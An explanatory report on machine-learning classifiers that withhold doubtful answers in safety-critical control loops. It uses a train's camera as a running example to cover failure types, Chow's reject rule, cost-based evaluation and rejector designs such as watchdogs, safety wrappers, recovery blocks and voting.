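# Classifiers that withhold an answer rather than give a wrong one in safety-critical control

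## How a classifier in a control loop can fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as images with a pedestrian and images without one. Most classifiers today come from machine learning, where a training procedure fits the rule to examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Engineers increasingly place these classifiers inside control loops. A sensor measures the world, the classifier interprets the measurement, a controller picks an action, an actuator such as a brake or a motor carries it out, and the cycle repeats. In a safety-critical loop, a bad action can injure or kill someone.

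No classifier for a hard task is right every time, so engineers have to decide what should happen on the inputs it gets wrong. One school of safety engineering holds that the classifier should, as far as possible, give no answer on those inputs, because the rest of the system can react to a missing answer but not to a wrong answer that looks right. Critics reply that many systems cannot safely stop whenever an answer is missing, or that the safety guarantee has to come from outside the classifier. Both sides rely on distinctions between kinds of failure, most of which are older than machine learning.

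### A camera on a train

Suppose a train's forward-facing camera passes an image to a classifier ten times a second. For each image, the classifier sends the controller one of three messages: "track clear", "obstacle" or "no answer". The controller then either lets the train run or applies the brakes.

A correct answer matches the state of the track. A *misclassification* is a wrong answer that the classifier presents as if it were right. In an *omission*, which many authors call a rejection or an abstention, the classifier signals to the rest of the system that it has no answer.

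| | Output "track clear" | Output "obstacle" | Output "no answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Track is clear** | Correct answer | Misclassification: the train brakes for nothing | Omission |
| **Obstacle on the track** | Misclassification: the train runs on | Correct answer | Omission |

The two misclassifications have very different consequences, but the controller cannot detect either one from the message alone. "Track clear" consists of the same bits whether or not a cow is standing on the rails. An omission gives the controller no information about the track, but the controller can detect that the information is missing.

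### Failure types

Avizienis, Laprie and Randell's *Dependability and its Threats* defines a system's service as its behaviour as its user perceives it, where the user may be another system. A service failure occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service. The camera's user is the train's controller, so whether the service has failed depends on what the controller receives, not on what happened inside the classifier. By this definition an omission is also a failure, because the controller needed an answer and did not get one.

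A misclassification is a *content failure*, meaning that the delivered information is wrong. An *omission failure* is a different type, in which an expected output does not arrive. A component is *fail-stop* if it can fail only by halting in a way that other components can detect.

In *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, a lecture that draws on his 1992 paper, Powell (2004) sorts failures by time and value. A component fails in time when it stops, omits an output, or delivers one too early or too late. It fails in value when it delivers something the receiver recognises as invalid (a signalled failure, which Powell calls "non-code") or an arbitrary wrong value that nothing signals. An explicit "no answer" message is therefore a signalled failure in value, and an unplugged camera is a failure in time. This report counts both as omissions, provided that the controller can detect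 both.

For the unplugged camera, seeing the failure takes a clock. Powell gives the condition for one process that queries another and waits for a reply. Let Δ be the longest time a message may travel and σ the longest time the other process may take to react. If the wait exceeds

2Δ + σ

then something has failed. With made-up figures of 10 milliseconds for each message and 60 for the classifier, the controller can raise the alarm after 80. If either bound is missing, it has no way to tell a dead camera from a slow one. Finding out *which* part failed takes more: one of the bounds has to be guaranteed, for instance because the cable cannot fail. A controller whose only response is to brake does not need that second piece of information.

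The type of failure also determines how much redundancy a system needs. In Powell's example, a group of redundant computers that must survive one faulty member needs two members if computers fail only by crashing, and four if they can fail in any way, including by sending false messages. To survive two faulty members, the group needs three members in the first case and seven in the second.

The cheaper design rests on an assumption about how its parts fail. Freiling and Armknecht, in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, trace the name for such an assumption to Powell's 1992 paper: a failure mode assertion, a precise statement of how a component may fail in time and in value. Powell calls the probability that the assertion holds in the real system its *assumption coverage*, and he relates it to dependability as follows, where X is the assumption:

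Pr(system behaves correctly) = Pr(system behaves correctly, given X) × Pr(X) + ε

The small term ε accounts for cases where X is false but the system behaves correctly by luck. If ε is negligible, the system's dependability cannot exceed Pr(X), whatever is proved about the design.

Powell illustrates the effect with computers that fail once in five years on average and a mission of ten hours. A rough calculation from those parameters shows that if 99.9% of failures are clean crashes, the two-computer design fails with a probability of about 5 in 10 million, compared with about 3 in 10 million for the four-computer design, which assumes nothing about how a computer fails. At 99.99%, the two-computer design is better, with a probability of about 1 in 10 million. So a controller designed for a component that "only ever fails by omission" may be simpler and safer than the alternative, or it may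 be worse, and which is true can depend on whether 99.9% or 99.99% of the component's failures are clean.

Engineers call a component *fail-controlled* if it fails only in specified ways, to an acceptable extent. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to machine learning. Its fail-controlled classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a check that withholds suspected misclassifications. This turns some wrong answers into omissions, but doesn't make the classifier right more often.

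### When silence means "nothing there"

A detector that fails to report a pedestrian has not "omitted" the pedestrian in the sense defined above, as a real design shows.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, and tested it in a driving simulator, as described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image, from a stream of ten per second, to a neural network that draws a box around any pedestrian it finds. The network gives the same output, no box, when the road is empty and when it fails to detect a pedestrian, which is a false negative. The rest of the system treats "no box" as "no pedestrian", which is wrong if a pedestrian is there. This *missed detection* therefore belongs with the misclassifications.

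SMIRK's network gives each candidate box a confidence score, and the team set the cut-off at 0.448 to keep false alarms rare. If a candidate scores 0.40, the network has found some evidence of a pedestrian, but the rest of the system receives the same output as for an empty road. The system therefore treats a doubtful detection as the absence of a pedestrian rather than as a withheld answer.

SMIRK also has a separate check for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the network's training data. A second network tries to reconstruct the camera image, and a poor reconstruction marks the image as unfamiliar. In SMIRK this check can only veto braking, although it seems like the kind of component that would produce omissions. The brakes need an active request, which SMIRK sends only if the detector finds a pedestrian, the image looks familiar and the detection passes a set of plausibility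 rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If a real pedestrian looks odd enough to fail the familiarity check, the brake controller receives nothing, just as on an empty road. It will continue to receive nothing for that pedestrian, because Borg and colleagues adopted the policy that an object rejected once stays rejected.

Borg and colleagues chose this arrangement because their hazard analysis rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but controllable, since the driver can still brake. It rated braking for a "ghost" as severe and barely controllable, since the driver cannot counteract it. SMIRK assists a driver who is already watching the road, and by default it leaves the braking to that driver.

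In an earlier paper also titled *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues consider a more automated vehicle. They suppose that a withheld answer from its pedestrian detector would probably trigger emergency braking, whereas the same omission in the less automated design leaves the vehicle moving.

### Permission that has to be renewed

Long before computers, railways adopted the default that a train may move only while something is actively giving it permission.

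The track circuit is the classic case. A weak current runs along the two rails of a section of track and holds up a relay at the far end, and the signal can show "proceed" only while the relay is up. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal changes to "stop". A broken wire or a flat battery also makes the relay drop. Nobody had to foresee each of these faults, because they all cut off the current that the signal needs to show "proceed". Air brakes on trains work the same way. Pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so a burst hose applies them.

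In electronic systems, a repeated message takes the place of the current. Khokhar and colleagues describe how traditional railway systems exchange data in cycles, either requested readings or plain "I am alive" messages, and treat a component that stays silent for many cycles in a row as malfunctioning. In PADRE, a 1990s railway automation project that Powell includes among his examples, the safety argument required known time limits for messages but no guarantee that the network would meet them. Only the system's availability, its ability to keep trains running, depended on messages eventually arriving on time.

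The effect of silence on the train with the camera then depends entirely on the controller's default:

| Controller's default | Silence, track clear | Silence, obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Brake unless "track clear" arrives | Train stops for nothing | Train brakes |
| Run unless "obstacle" arrives | Train runs, rightly | Train runs into the obstacle |

If a train's controller brakes whenever the classifier withholds an answer, it may stop the train unnecessarily. If it keeps the train moving instead, the train may hit an obstacle. Designers can also combine the two defaults, for instance by letting the controller act on the last "track clear" for a few cycles before it brakes.

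The permission rule protects against missing permission but not against false permission. If the classifier sends "track clear" while the cow is on the rails, the train proceeds. The same happens if the camera freezes and the classifier keeps correctly judging an image from a minute ago. A controller can guard against a frozen camera by requiring a fresh time stamp with every message, but the time stamp can also be wrong. Powell's list of things that can be wrong in value includes the time at which the data were created, so an old image with a new time stamp is a content failure.

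### Safe states and deadlines

Braking when the classifier withholds an answer makes sense only if braking leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which the system poses no unacceptable risk. For a train, the usual example is standstill. A system is *fail-safe* if its designers have arranged for failures to lead to the safe state.

The system also has to reach a safe state in time. The *fault-tolerant time interval* is the longest time a fault may last before it can cause harm if nothing is done. It starts when the fault occurs, so the system has to detect the fault, decide to act and finish acting within that interval. For the train, this includes the time it takes to slow down.

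After an omission, when the camera outputs "no answer", the controller can start to react in the same tenth of a second, but after a misclassification such as a false "track clear", this interval runs with no sign of an error until a later image yields the right answer or another sensor contradicts the camera. Designers do allow for brief errors of this sort. One of SMIRK's requirements is that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a nearby pedestrian in at most one image. A single missed frame uses up a tenth of a second of the four seconds that remain when the radar first raises the alarm, but an error that persists from frame to frame can use up all four.

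Some systems have no safe state within reach. Zoppi and colleagues note that stopping is not an option in aerospace, so the rest of an aircraft has to tolerate a missing answer in some other way. This calls for a *fail-operational* design, which keeps the system working after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. In *Understanding Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Cristian (1991) similarly distinguished fault-tolerant systems that show a well-defined failure behaviour when components fail from those that mask the failures from their users. The train could do either. It could brake when the camera gives no answer, or switch to a second sensor, continue at lower speed, and brake only if that sensor gives no answer either.

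A fail-stop component responds to a fault by stopping its output in a way the rest of the system can detect. Whether the result is safe depends on that system. Fail-stop and fail-safe are easy to confuse because they so often coincide on a railway. A fail-stop camera can be part of a fail-safe train, but in an aircraft that has no substitute for the camera, losing its output could cause a crash.

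## The case for withholding doubtful answers

Since 2024, dependability researchers Tommaso Zoppi, Fahad Ahmed Khokhar, Andrea Ceccarelli, Leonardo Montecchi and Andrea Bondavalli, most of them at the University of Florence, have argued that classifiers in critical systems should withhold doubtful answers. They assume that no amount of further work will produce a classifier that is always right on a hard task, so they want to turn as many errors as possible into omissions.

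Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues trace misclassifications to poorly chosen learning algorithms, scarce or biased training data, and problems that arise after deployment. A deployed classifier may meet out-of-distribution inputs, images that an attacker has altered, or conditions that no longer match the training data. Bondavalli (2024), in *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems*, complains that engineers are using technologies they have not mastered to give critical systems increasingly sophisticated functions in increasingly unpredictable environments.

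Avizienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. An engineer can therefore make failures rarer or make them less severe. Most machine-learning research tries to make them rarer. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) propose making them less severe. They conclude that a system can justifiably rely on a component that is often wrong, provided that its wrong answers seldom get through. They point out that people already trust surgeons, drivers and pilots in this way, although none of them is perfect.

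Supporters of withholding can also appeal to precedent. Engineers have long built critical systems from parts whose reliability they cannot confirm, such as off-the-shelf components, by adding a monitor that blocks suspicious outputs. Khokhar, in a doctoral thesis on fail-controlled classifiers, calls withholding an output a "proven-in-use" design pattern. This precedent supports the part of the design that responds to a missing output more strongly than the part that detects a bad one. A monitor on a conventional component can often check an invariant, for instance that a speed reading never jumps by 100 km/h in a tenth of a second. Nobody can write down an invariant that separates a true "track clear" from a false one, so the rejector has to rely on indirect signs of error.

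### Varshney's "safe fail"

The idea is older than the Florence group's papers. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for machine learning counterparts to four general strategies from safety engineering. Engineers can exclude a hazard, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. They can build in reserves, so that a structure can bear more than its intended load. They can add procedures such as audits and warnings. Or they can design the system to remain safe when it fails, which Varshney calls "safe fail". His examples are electrical fuses, dead man's switches on trains and safety valves on boilers.

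In Varshney's account, a classifier fails safely by reporting that it cannot give a reliable answer. A person then examines the input and decides. This suits the applications he considers, such as medical diagnosis and loan approval, where decisions are few and can wait. When a train's camera takes ten images a second, a person has no time to examine the doubtful ones, so the Florence group relies mainly on the surrounding system to react automatically.

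A dangerous current melts a fuse directly, but a wrong answer has no such effect on a rejector. The rejector usually relies instead on how close the input is to the *decision boundary*, the dividing line between inputs that receive different answers. Varshney accepts this where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary then runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where examples are sparse or absent, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the learning method. Distance from it is then a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because an input can lie far from the boundary without resembling anything in the training data. Varshney therefore proposes sending every rare combination of features to a person, however confident the classifier is.

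### What a control system can do with an omission

Khokhar and colleagues' plainest example is a car that reads traffic lights and signs. Confusing red with green can kill someone, but the car can go without an answer now and then, as long as the right one arrives early enough for it to brake or steer away. In a made-up case, a car travels at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and needs 30 metres to stop. If its camera can read a light from 80 metres and takes ten images a second, it captures about 36 images before the car must brake. The rejector could withhold an answer for most of them, provided that at least one clear image is left. If doubt persists, Khokhar and colleagues would have the car consult another source, such as GPS data, or alert the driver.

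Pedestrian detection is a harder case because a single withheld answer may trigger emergency braking. Khokhar and colleagues still expect designers to prefer that to the risk of hitting someone. This assumes that the classifier gives "no pedestrian" as an explicit answer, which the rejector can withhold. A detector like SMIRK's outputs nothing when it finds no pedestrian, so it would first need a separate way to signal "no answer".

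Railways fit the proposal best, because their control systems already react when a component gives no output for many cycles. An ordinary classifier doesn't fit this scheme well because it always answers, however poor the input. Khokhar and colleagues argue that this has held classifiers back in uses such as visual inspection and rail maintenance management. A fail-controlled classifier can withhold its answer, and if it does so repeatedly, the existing control system stops the component and puts the whole system in a safe state.

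In their 2026 paper, Khokhar and colleagues concede that an aircraft has no such reaction because it cannot stop. They also admit that handling omissions "is not trivial" in general, since the right reaction depends on the domain and the particular system. The experiments behind the proposal run classifiers on stored tables and images, not in a moving car or train. The claim that the surrounding system will handle omissions safely therefore rests on engineering judgement, which is strong for a train with a working brake and much weaker elsewhere.

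### Counting what the rejector does

Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues use a few probabilities to describe a fail-controlled classifier. The original classifier is right with probability α, its accuracy, and wrong with probability ε = 1 − α. Adding a rejector splits each probability in two.

- α<sub>w</sub> is the probability of a right answer that the rejector lets through.
- φ<sub>c</sub> is the probability of an unnecessary omission, where the withheld answer would have been right.
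- φ<sub>m</sub> is the probability that the rejector withholds an answer that would have been wrong.
- ε<sub>w</sub> is the probability of a residual misclassification, a wrong answer that gets through.

The omission rate is φ = φ<sub>m</sub> + φ<sub>c</sub>. Two identities follow, because the rejector either delivers or withholds each answer:

α<sub>w</sub> + φ<sub>c</sub> = α

φ<sub>m</sub> + ε<sub>w</sub> = ε

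In an invented example, a classifier makes 1,000 decisions, 880 right and 120 wrong, and a rejector withholds 180 of the answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delivered** | 800 (α<sub>w</sub> = 0.80) | 20 (ε<sub>w</sub> = 0.02) | 820 |
| **Withheld** | 80 (φ<sub>c</sub> = 0.08) | 100 (φ<sub>m</sub> = 0.10) | 180 (φ = 0.18) |
| **Total** | 880 (α = 0.88) | 120 (ε = 0.12) | 1,000 |

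The rejector corrects no wrong answers, and it discards 80 right ones. Because an omission also counts as a failure, total failures rise from 120 to 200. However, failures that the controller cannot detect fall from 120 to 20, and 97.6% of the answers it receives are right, up from 88%.

Two ratios, known in machine learning as recall and precision, summarise the rejector's performance. Recall, φ<sub>m</sub>/ε, is the share of all misclassifications that the rejector catches, here 100 of 120, or 83%. Precision, φ<sub>m</sub>/φ, is the share of omissions that were justified, here 100 of 180, or 56%. A designer needs both because either is easy to maximise alone. A rejector that withholds every answer has 100% recall but is useless, while one that withholds a single wrong answer has perfect precision but leaves 119 errors in place. Khokhar and colleagues advise designers who want fewer misclassifications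 to prioritise recall and then check that precision is high enough.

A precision of 56% is well above chance. If the rejector had picked its 180 answers at random, about 22 of them would have been wrong, for a precision of 12%. A random rejector's precision equals, on average, the classifier's original error rate, so a precision figure means little without that rate.

The second identity also shows that the classifier's accuracy still matters a great deal, because it determines how often the train must do without an answer. Suppose a safety case allows one residual misclassification per 1,000 decisions. If the classifier makes 120 errors in those 1,000 decisions, even a perfect rejector has to withhold 119 answers. If the classifier makes only 20 errors, the rejector has to withhold 19. This qualifies the group's claim, in their 2026 paper, that pursuing a correct classifier is a waste of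 time and resources.

### How much doubt is too much?

A rejector needs a cut-off. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule in 1957, for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an omission costs C<sub>o</sub> and a misclassification costs C<sub>m</sub>. For a given input, let p be the probability that the classifier's best answer is wrong. Delivering that answer costs p × C<sub>m</sub> on average, and withholding it costs C<sub>o</sub> for certain. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

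p × C<sub>m</sub> > C<sub>o</sub>, or equivalently p > C<sub>o</sub> / C<sub>m</sub>

Only how bad a wrong answer is relative to a withheld one matters, so it is enough to judge how many unnecessary stops would be as bad as one collision, without putting a price on the collision. *How do you feel?* (2023), a study of automated decisions about hate speech, reaches the same result and notes that the best policy rejects almost every decision when errors are very harmful.

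Withholding doubtful answers makes sense only for some penalties. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey by Hendrickx and colleagues, requires the penalty for withholding to be higher than the penalty for a right answer and lower than the penalty for a wrong one. The limit is tighter with two classes, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time. Withholding then never helps if its penalty is more than half the penalty for a wrong answer.

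If a misclassification is 1,000 times as bad as an omission, Chow's rule withholds every answer with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the classifier must be at least 99.9% confident to answer. Designers who pick a cut-off by feel are implicitly deciding how much worse an error is than an omission. Khokhar and colleagues imagine three rejectors with cut-offs of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.7 that all receive the same verdict, "normal network traffic", with a confidence of 0.91. The first withholds it and the other two accept it. By Chow's rule, those cut-offs are right if an error is 100, 10 and about 3 times as bad as an omission, respectively.

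The best policy for the invented classifier above depends on the cost ratio. The table gives the total cost of 1,000 decisions, with the cost of one omission as the unit.

| Cost of one misclassification | Deliver everything | Withhold 180 | Withhold everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 380 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | 20,180 | 1,000 |

If a wrong answer is 10 times as bad as a withheld one, the rejector is well worth having. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the rejector cuts the total loss by 83%, but never answering would lead to a far smaller loss. The break-even ratio is 41 to 1, because 20 of the 820 answers the classifier delivers are wrong. At 1,000 to 1, the classifier would need fewer than one wrong answer in those 820 to be better than never answering. A large drop in misclassifications is therefore not by itself evidence that a fail-controlled classifier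 is good enough for a safety-critical loop.

Safety engineers may object to weighing collisions against delays, and many of them work with a fixed limit on dangerous failures instead. Chow's rule still works with such a limit. It withholds the most doubtful answers first, so it leaves the fewest errors for any given number of withheld answers. A designer can keep tightening the cut-off until the remaining errors fall below the limit.

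All of this assumes that the designer knows p. In practice the designer has only a confidence score, and the rule works only if that score is *calibrated*, meaning that about 999 in 1,000 answers given with 99.9% confidence are right. Suppose a network's confidence is 99.95% on a group of images, but only 99% of its answers are right. The rejector lets all of them through. If a wrong answer is 1,000 times as harmful as a withheld one, the expected harm from each answer is ten times what it would have been if the answer had been withheld. Such overconfidence is common. Khokhar and colleagues themselves cite work on a broad family of neural networks whose confidence is nearly always high far from the training data, the same region where Varshney distrusted the decision boundary. They describe rejecting overconfident answers on unknown inputs as an open problem without best practices.

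One way to reduce the dependence on p is to stop estimating it, since Chow's rule requires only knowing whether the chance of error is above the cut-off. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, train an ensemble of classifiers to account for the penalties for different errors, which avoids estimating the probability of each class. They have medical diagnosis and product inspection in mind. The classifiers still learn from examples, though, so the method offers no obvious protection on inputs unlike any of those examples.

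### Choosing a classifier by what its errors cost

If a classifier may withhold answers, accuracy is a poor basis for choosing one. Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, propose a replacement that works like an exam with negative marking. A right answer earns 1 point, an omission earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points. In the notation used above, the average value per decision is

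V = α<sub>w</sub> − k × ε<sub>w</sub>

Ignoring the classifier and always taking the default path, which in their setting usually means asking a human expert, has a value of zero. A classifier with a negative value does more harm than good.

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an omission scores 0, an examinee who is right with probability c expects to gain c − k(1 − c) by answering. This is positive only if c exceeds k/(k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1 and about 91% for k = 10. This is Chow's rule in different units. An omission scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores k + 1 less, so the ratio C<sub>o</sub>/C<sub>m</sub> is 1/(k + 1). At k = 10, the invented classifier has a value of −0.32 if it delivers every answer and 0.60 if it uses its rejector.

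When k = 0, a wrong answer counts the same as no answer, so there is no reason to withhold answers and V equals the accuracy. Engineers often prefer accuracy because it doesn't require them to estimate how harmful an error is. Sayin and colleagues reply that ranking classifiers by accuracy already assumes k = 0, which is about the worst estimate one could make for a critical system.

Sayin and colleagues tested how much this matters by having models classify hate speech, clickbait, and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The review models were trained on one kind of product and tested on another. On electronics reviews, the most accurate of the four models was an elaborate one called mttri, with 80.8%, against 76.2% for logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. But at k = 10, mttri scored −0.58 and logistic regression 0.033. This was partly because the models were overconfident.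 After a simple adjustment to their confidence scores, mttri rose to 0, which means it added no value, and logistic regression rose to 0.098, about a tenth of what a classifier that was always right would score.

Weighting errors by their cost, without allowing for omissions, did not solve the problem. On DVD reviews, with one type of error ten times as costly as the other, the usual cost-weighted error rate ranked a neural network with a value of −0.193 above logistic regression, which had a value of 0.251.

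Some errors are also worse than others on a railway, and Sayin and colleagues account for this by deriving a separate cut-off for each class. If the train brakes whenever the camera gives no answer, withholding a false "obstacle" message still causes a needless stop. There is therefore no benefit in withholding an "obstacle" message, however doubtful it is, and the strict cut-off should apply only to "track clear".

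None of these text tasks resembles a control loop, and a penalty of 10 is small compared with what a collision would warrant. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) came closer to engineering practice in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*. They evaluated classifiers on tabular data for predicting failures and detecting errors and intrusions, and counted the cost of rejected answers. Again, the cost-based evaluation often selected a different classifier from the one that standard measures favoured. This is good evidence against choosing a classifier by accuracy, but it does not establish what the costs are.

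According to *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a review of how people and learned models can share decisions, the main drawback of this approach is that someone must set the penalty for an omission in advance, and in some applications nobody can. One alternative in the review is to fix the share of inputs that the classifier must answer. For a train, this seems to put the priorities in the wrong order, since it guarantees the share of answers first and accepts whatever error rate results. The survey by Hendrickx and colleagues describes a more useful option: plotting accuracy against the omission rate for a range of penalties, then choosing a cut-off once the penalty is known.

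In a control loop, the cost of an omission also changes over time. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* notes that researchers typically treat this cost as constant, although it may vary. The first missing answer from the train's camera may do almost no harm, because another image follows a tenth of a second later, but the one that makes the controller brake stops the train. If C<sub>o</sub> rises as a gap grows longer, Chow's rule relaxes the cut-off, and the classifier would deliver more doubtful "track clear" messages the longer it had gone without a good view. An engineer with a fixed limit on dangerous errors could not allow that and would have to accept the stop.

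## How a classifier is built to withhold an answer

Designs for a rejector differ mainly in how they produce the number that the cut-off is applied to. Khokhar and colleagues describe nine designs in their 2025 paper, most of them adapted from older ways of making unreliable hardware and software fail safely. Five add a check to a single classifier, and four combine several classifiers that can each withhold an answer.

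### Checks on a single classifier

A *self-checking classifier* produces its own measure of trust while it computes its answer. The measure can be the input's distance from the decision boundary, and the classifier withholds its answer when that distance is too small. This takes almost no extra time if the classifier already calculates a score to decide which side of the boundary an input is on. This check misses errors far from the boundary, as Varshney pointed out. Khokhar and colleagues add that standard machine-learning libraries do not supply such a measure by default, so engineers have to build one themselves.

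A *watchdog timer* measures how long the classifier takes to produce an answer, but doesn't check the answer itself. If an answer comes too early, the timer raises an alert, which the designer can have the system treat as an omission. An answer that comes too late is already an omission. The timer adds very little overhead and works with any classifier. It can reveal an overloaded processor or malicious software that slows the machine down. But a false "track clear" usually takes as long to compute as a true one, so the timer misses most misclassifications. Engineers also have to set new limits whenever the hardware changes.

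An *input check* looks for camera damage, signs of tampering or out-of-distribution inputs, and triggers an omission if it finds any. If it runs before the classifier, the system can skip the classifier for rejected images, but accepted images take longer to process because the two steps run in sequence. Running them in parallel avoids this delay but takes more computing power. Either way, as Khokhar and colleagues point out, engineers usually have to train a second model. The check doesn't use the classifier's answer, so it cannot catch an error on an ordinary-looking image. It also withholds answers unnecessarily when an image is unusual but the classifier could have classified it correctly.

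Some input checks also repair the image. Like SMIRK's familiarity check, they use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image often contains less noise than the original, so the system can pass it to the classifier instead. On a railway, however, an autoencoder trained on pictures of clear track could remove a cow along with the noise. The difference between the original and rebuilt images would then be the only remaining sign of the cow, so the system would have to withhold an answer when that difference was too large, regardless of the classifier's output.

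The *output check* is the simplest design. Most classifiers give each class a probability, and the check withholds the answer if the highest probability is below a cut-off. In the example from the previous section, the classifier gives some network traffic a 0.91 probability of being normal and a 0.09 probability of being an attack.

| Cut-off | Answer "normal" | Distance of 0.91 from the cut-off |
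|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Withheld | 0.08 below |
| 0.90 | Delivered | 0.01 above |
| 0.70 | Delivered | 0.21 above |

For a probability of 0.91, Khokhar and colleagues assign more confidence to the decision of the rejector with a cut-off of 0.70 than to that of the one with 0.90, because 0.91 is further from 0.70. This confidence describes the rejector rather than the traffic, since lowering a cut-off widens the margin without making the answer any more likely to be right. A system that passes a trust score to other components should therefore pass on the probability instead of the margin.

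An alternative measure is the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly over the classes. For K classes with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub>, and scaled so that its maximum is 1, it is

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> log p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>K</sub> log p<sub>K</sub>) / log K

The check withholds the answer when the entropy, H, is too high. For the network traffic, H is 0.44. With only two classes, entropy always falls as the higher probability rises, so a cut-off on entropy is equivalent to a cut-off on that probability. Entropy cut-offs of 0.08, 0.47 and 0.88 would reproduce the three decisions in the table.

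With more than two classes, entropy and the top probability can lead to different decisions. Suppose a classifier with five classes gives its best answer a probability of 0.6. If one other class has the remaining 0.4, the normalised entropy H is 0.42, but if the four other classes have 0.1 each, H is 0.76. An entropy cut-off of 0.5 would withhold only the second answer. Yet if the probabilities are calibrated, both answers have a 40% chance of being wrong, and Chow's rule would either accept both or withhold both. Entropy is therefore worth using only if the top probability is poorly calibrated and entropy indicates errors better.

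Both versions of the output check take negligible time, and both miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. If a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, gives every answer a probability of 1, no cut-off can separate its good answers from its bad ones. For classifiers whose probabilities vary, Khokhar and colleagues also tried setting the cut-off at the 15th percentile of the top probabilities on held-out data, so that each classifier withholds about 15% of its answers. This makes omission rates comparable across classifiers, but it sets the rate regardless of how many answers are wrong.

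A *safety wrapper* can use information from before, during and after the classifier's calculation. The simplest kind combines an input check with an output check and withholds the answer if either finds a problem. It still misses confident errors on ordinary-looking images, and it withholds an answer unnecessarily whenever either check raises a false alarm. If engineers have access to the classifier's internals, the wrapper can also save time by monitoring which artificial neurons are active while the classifier is running. Such wrappers take a lot of work to design and tune, and Khokhar and colleagues warn that a finely tuned one may struggle when the system's behaviour changes even slightly.

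*Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) describes SPROUT, which decides whether to withhold a classifier's answer without access to the classifier's internals. It uses nine measures of uncertainty, including top probability and entropy. Another measure compares the answer with that of a second classifier. SPROUT also finds the 19 data points most similar to the input and counts how many the main classifier puts in the same class, since a mixed result suggests that small changes to the input could change the answer. A random forest, which is a group of decision trees, then uses all nine measures to decide whether to deliver or withhold the answer. Zoppi and colleagues trained it on more than 13 million examples, each of which recorded the measures for one answer and whether that answer was right.

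Top probability and entropy add no noticeable delay to SPROUT, but the comparison with similar data points is slow. The forest also relied on that comparison least, so a designer whose system must respond quickly could drop it first. Because the forest learned what errors look like from past data, it may miss new kinds of error.

### Combining several classifiers

*Recovery blocks* run several fail-controlled classifiers in sequence. If one withholds its answer, the next one runs. The system delivers the first answer that passes its own classifier's check, and produces an omission only if every classifier withholds. The running time therefore varies from image to image. Suppose a train receives an image every 100 milliseconds and has four classifiers that take 30 milliseconds each. An easy image takes 30 milliseconds, but an image on which all four withhold takes 120, so the system is still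 processing it when the next image arrives. The delays are longest on the images where the controller most needs an early warning.

Khokhar and colleagues recommend running the strictest classifiers first, meaning those that let few errors through even if they withhold many answers. The order does not change the number of omissions, because the system omits an answer only when every classifier withholds. It does determine which classifier's answer the system delivers when several would give one.

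In an invented example, a lenient classifier answers all 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. A strict classifier answers 600 of them, gets 5 wrong, and withholds an answer on the other 400. The lenient classifier makes 30 of its errors on those 600 images and 70 on the other 400. If the lenient classifier runs first, it answers every image, so the strict one never runs and the system makes 100 errors. If the strict classifier runs first, the lenient one answers only the 400 withheld images, and the system makes 75 errors, 5 from the strict classifier and 70 from the lenient one.

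That gain is modest because the last classifier in this sequence never withholds an answer. Adding a classifier to the end can only turn omissions into answers, some of which will be wrong. Recovery blocks therefore mainly increase the number of answers, and a designer who cares most about residual misclassifications should end the sequence with a classifier that withholds doubtful answers. The design also cannot catch a confident error by an early classifier, since the later ones never process that image. Khokhar and colleagues advise running fast classifiers early as well, to keep the average time down, which is a problem if the strictest classifier is also the slowest.

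*Voting* runs n classifiers on the same input. Under a *k-out-of-n* rule, the system delivers an answer if at least k classifiers agree on it and otherwise withholds one. This takes as long as the slowest classifier if each has its own processor, or the sum of their times if they all share one. Voting cannot catch a wrong answer that at least k classifiers agree on.

A classifier that withholds should support no answer, but it should still count towards the total, n. Suppose three of five classifiers must agree, and two output "track clear", one outputs "obstacle" and two withhold. "Track clear" is one vote short, so the system withholds. A majority vote among only the classifiers that answered would have chosen "track clear" by two votes to one. Under that rule, if four withheld, the fifth would decide alone. Always requiring three votes lets the system answer when two classifiers withhold,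 and it stops any two faulty classifiers from getting a wrong answer through. If the train brakes whenever the system withholds, only "track clear" needs three votes.

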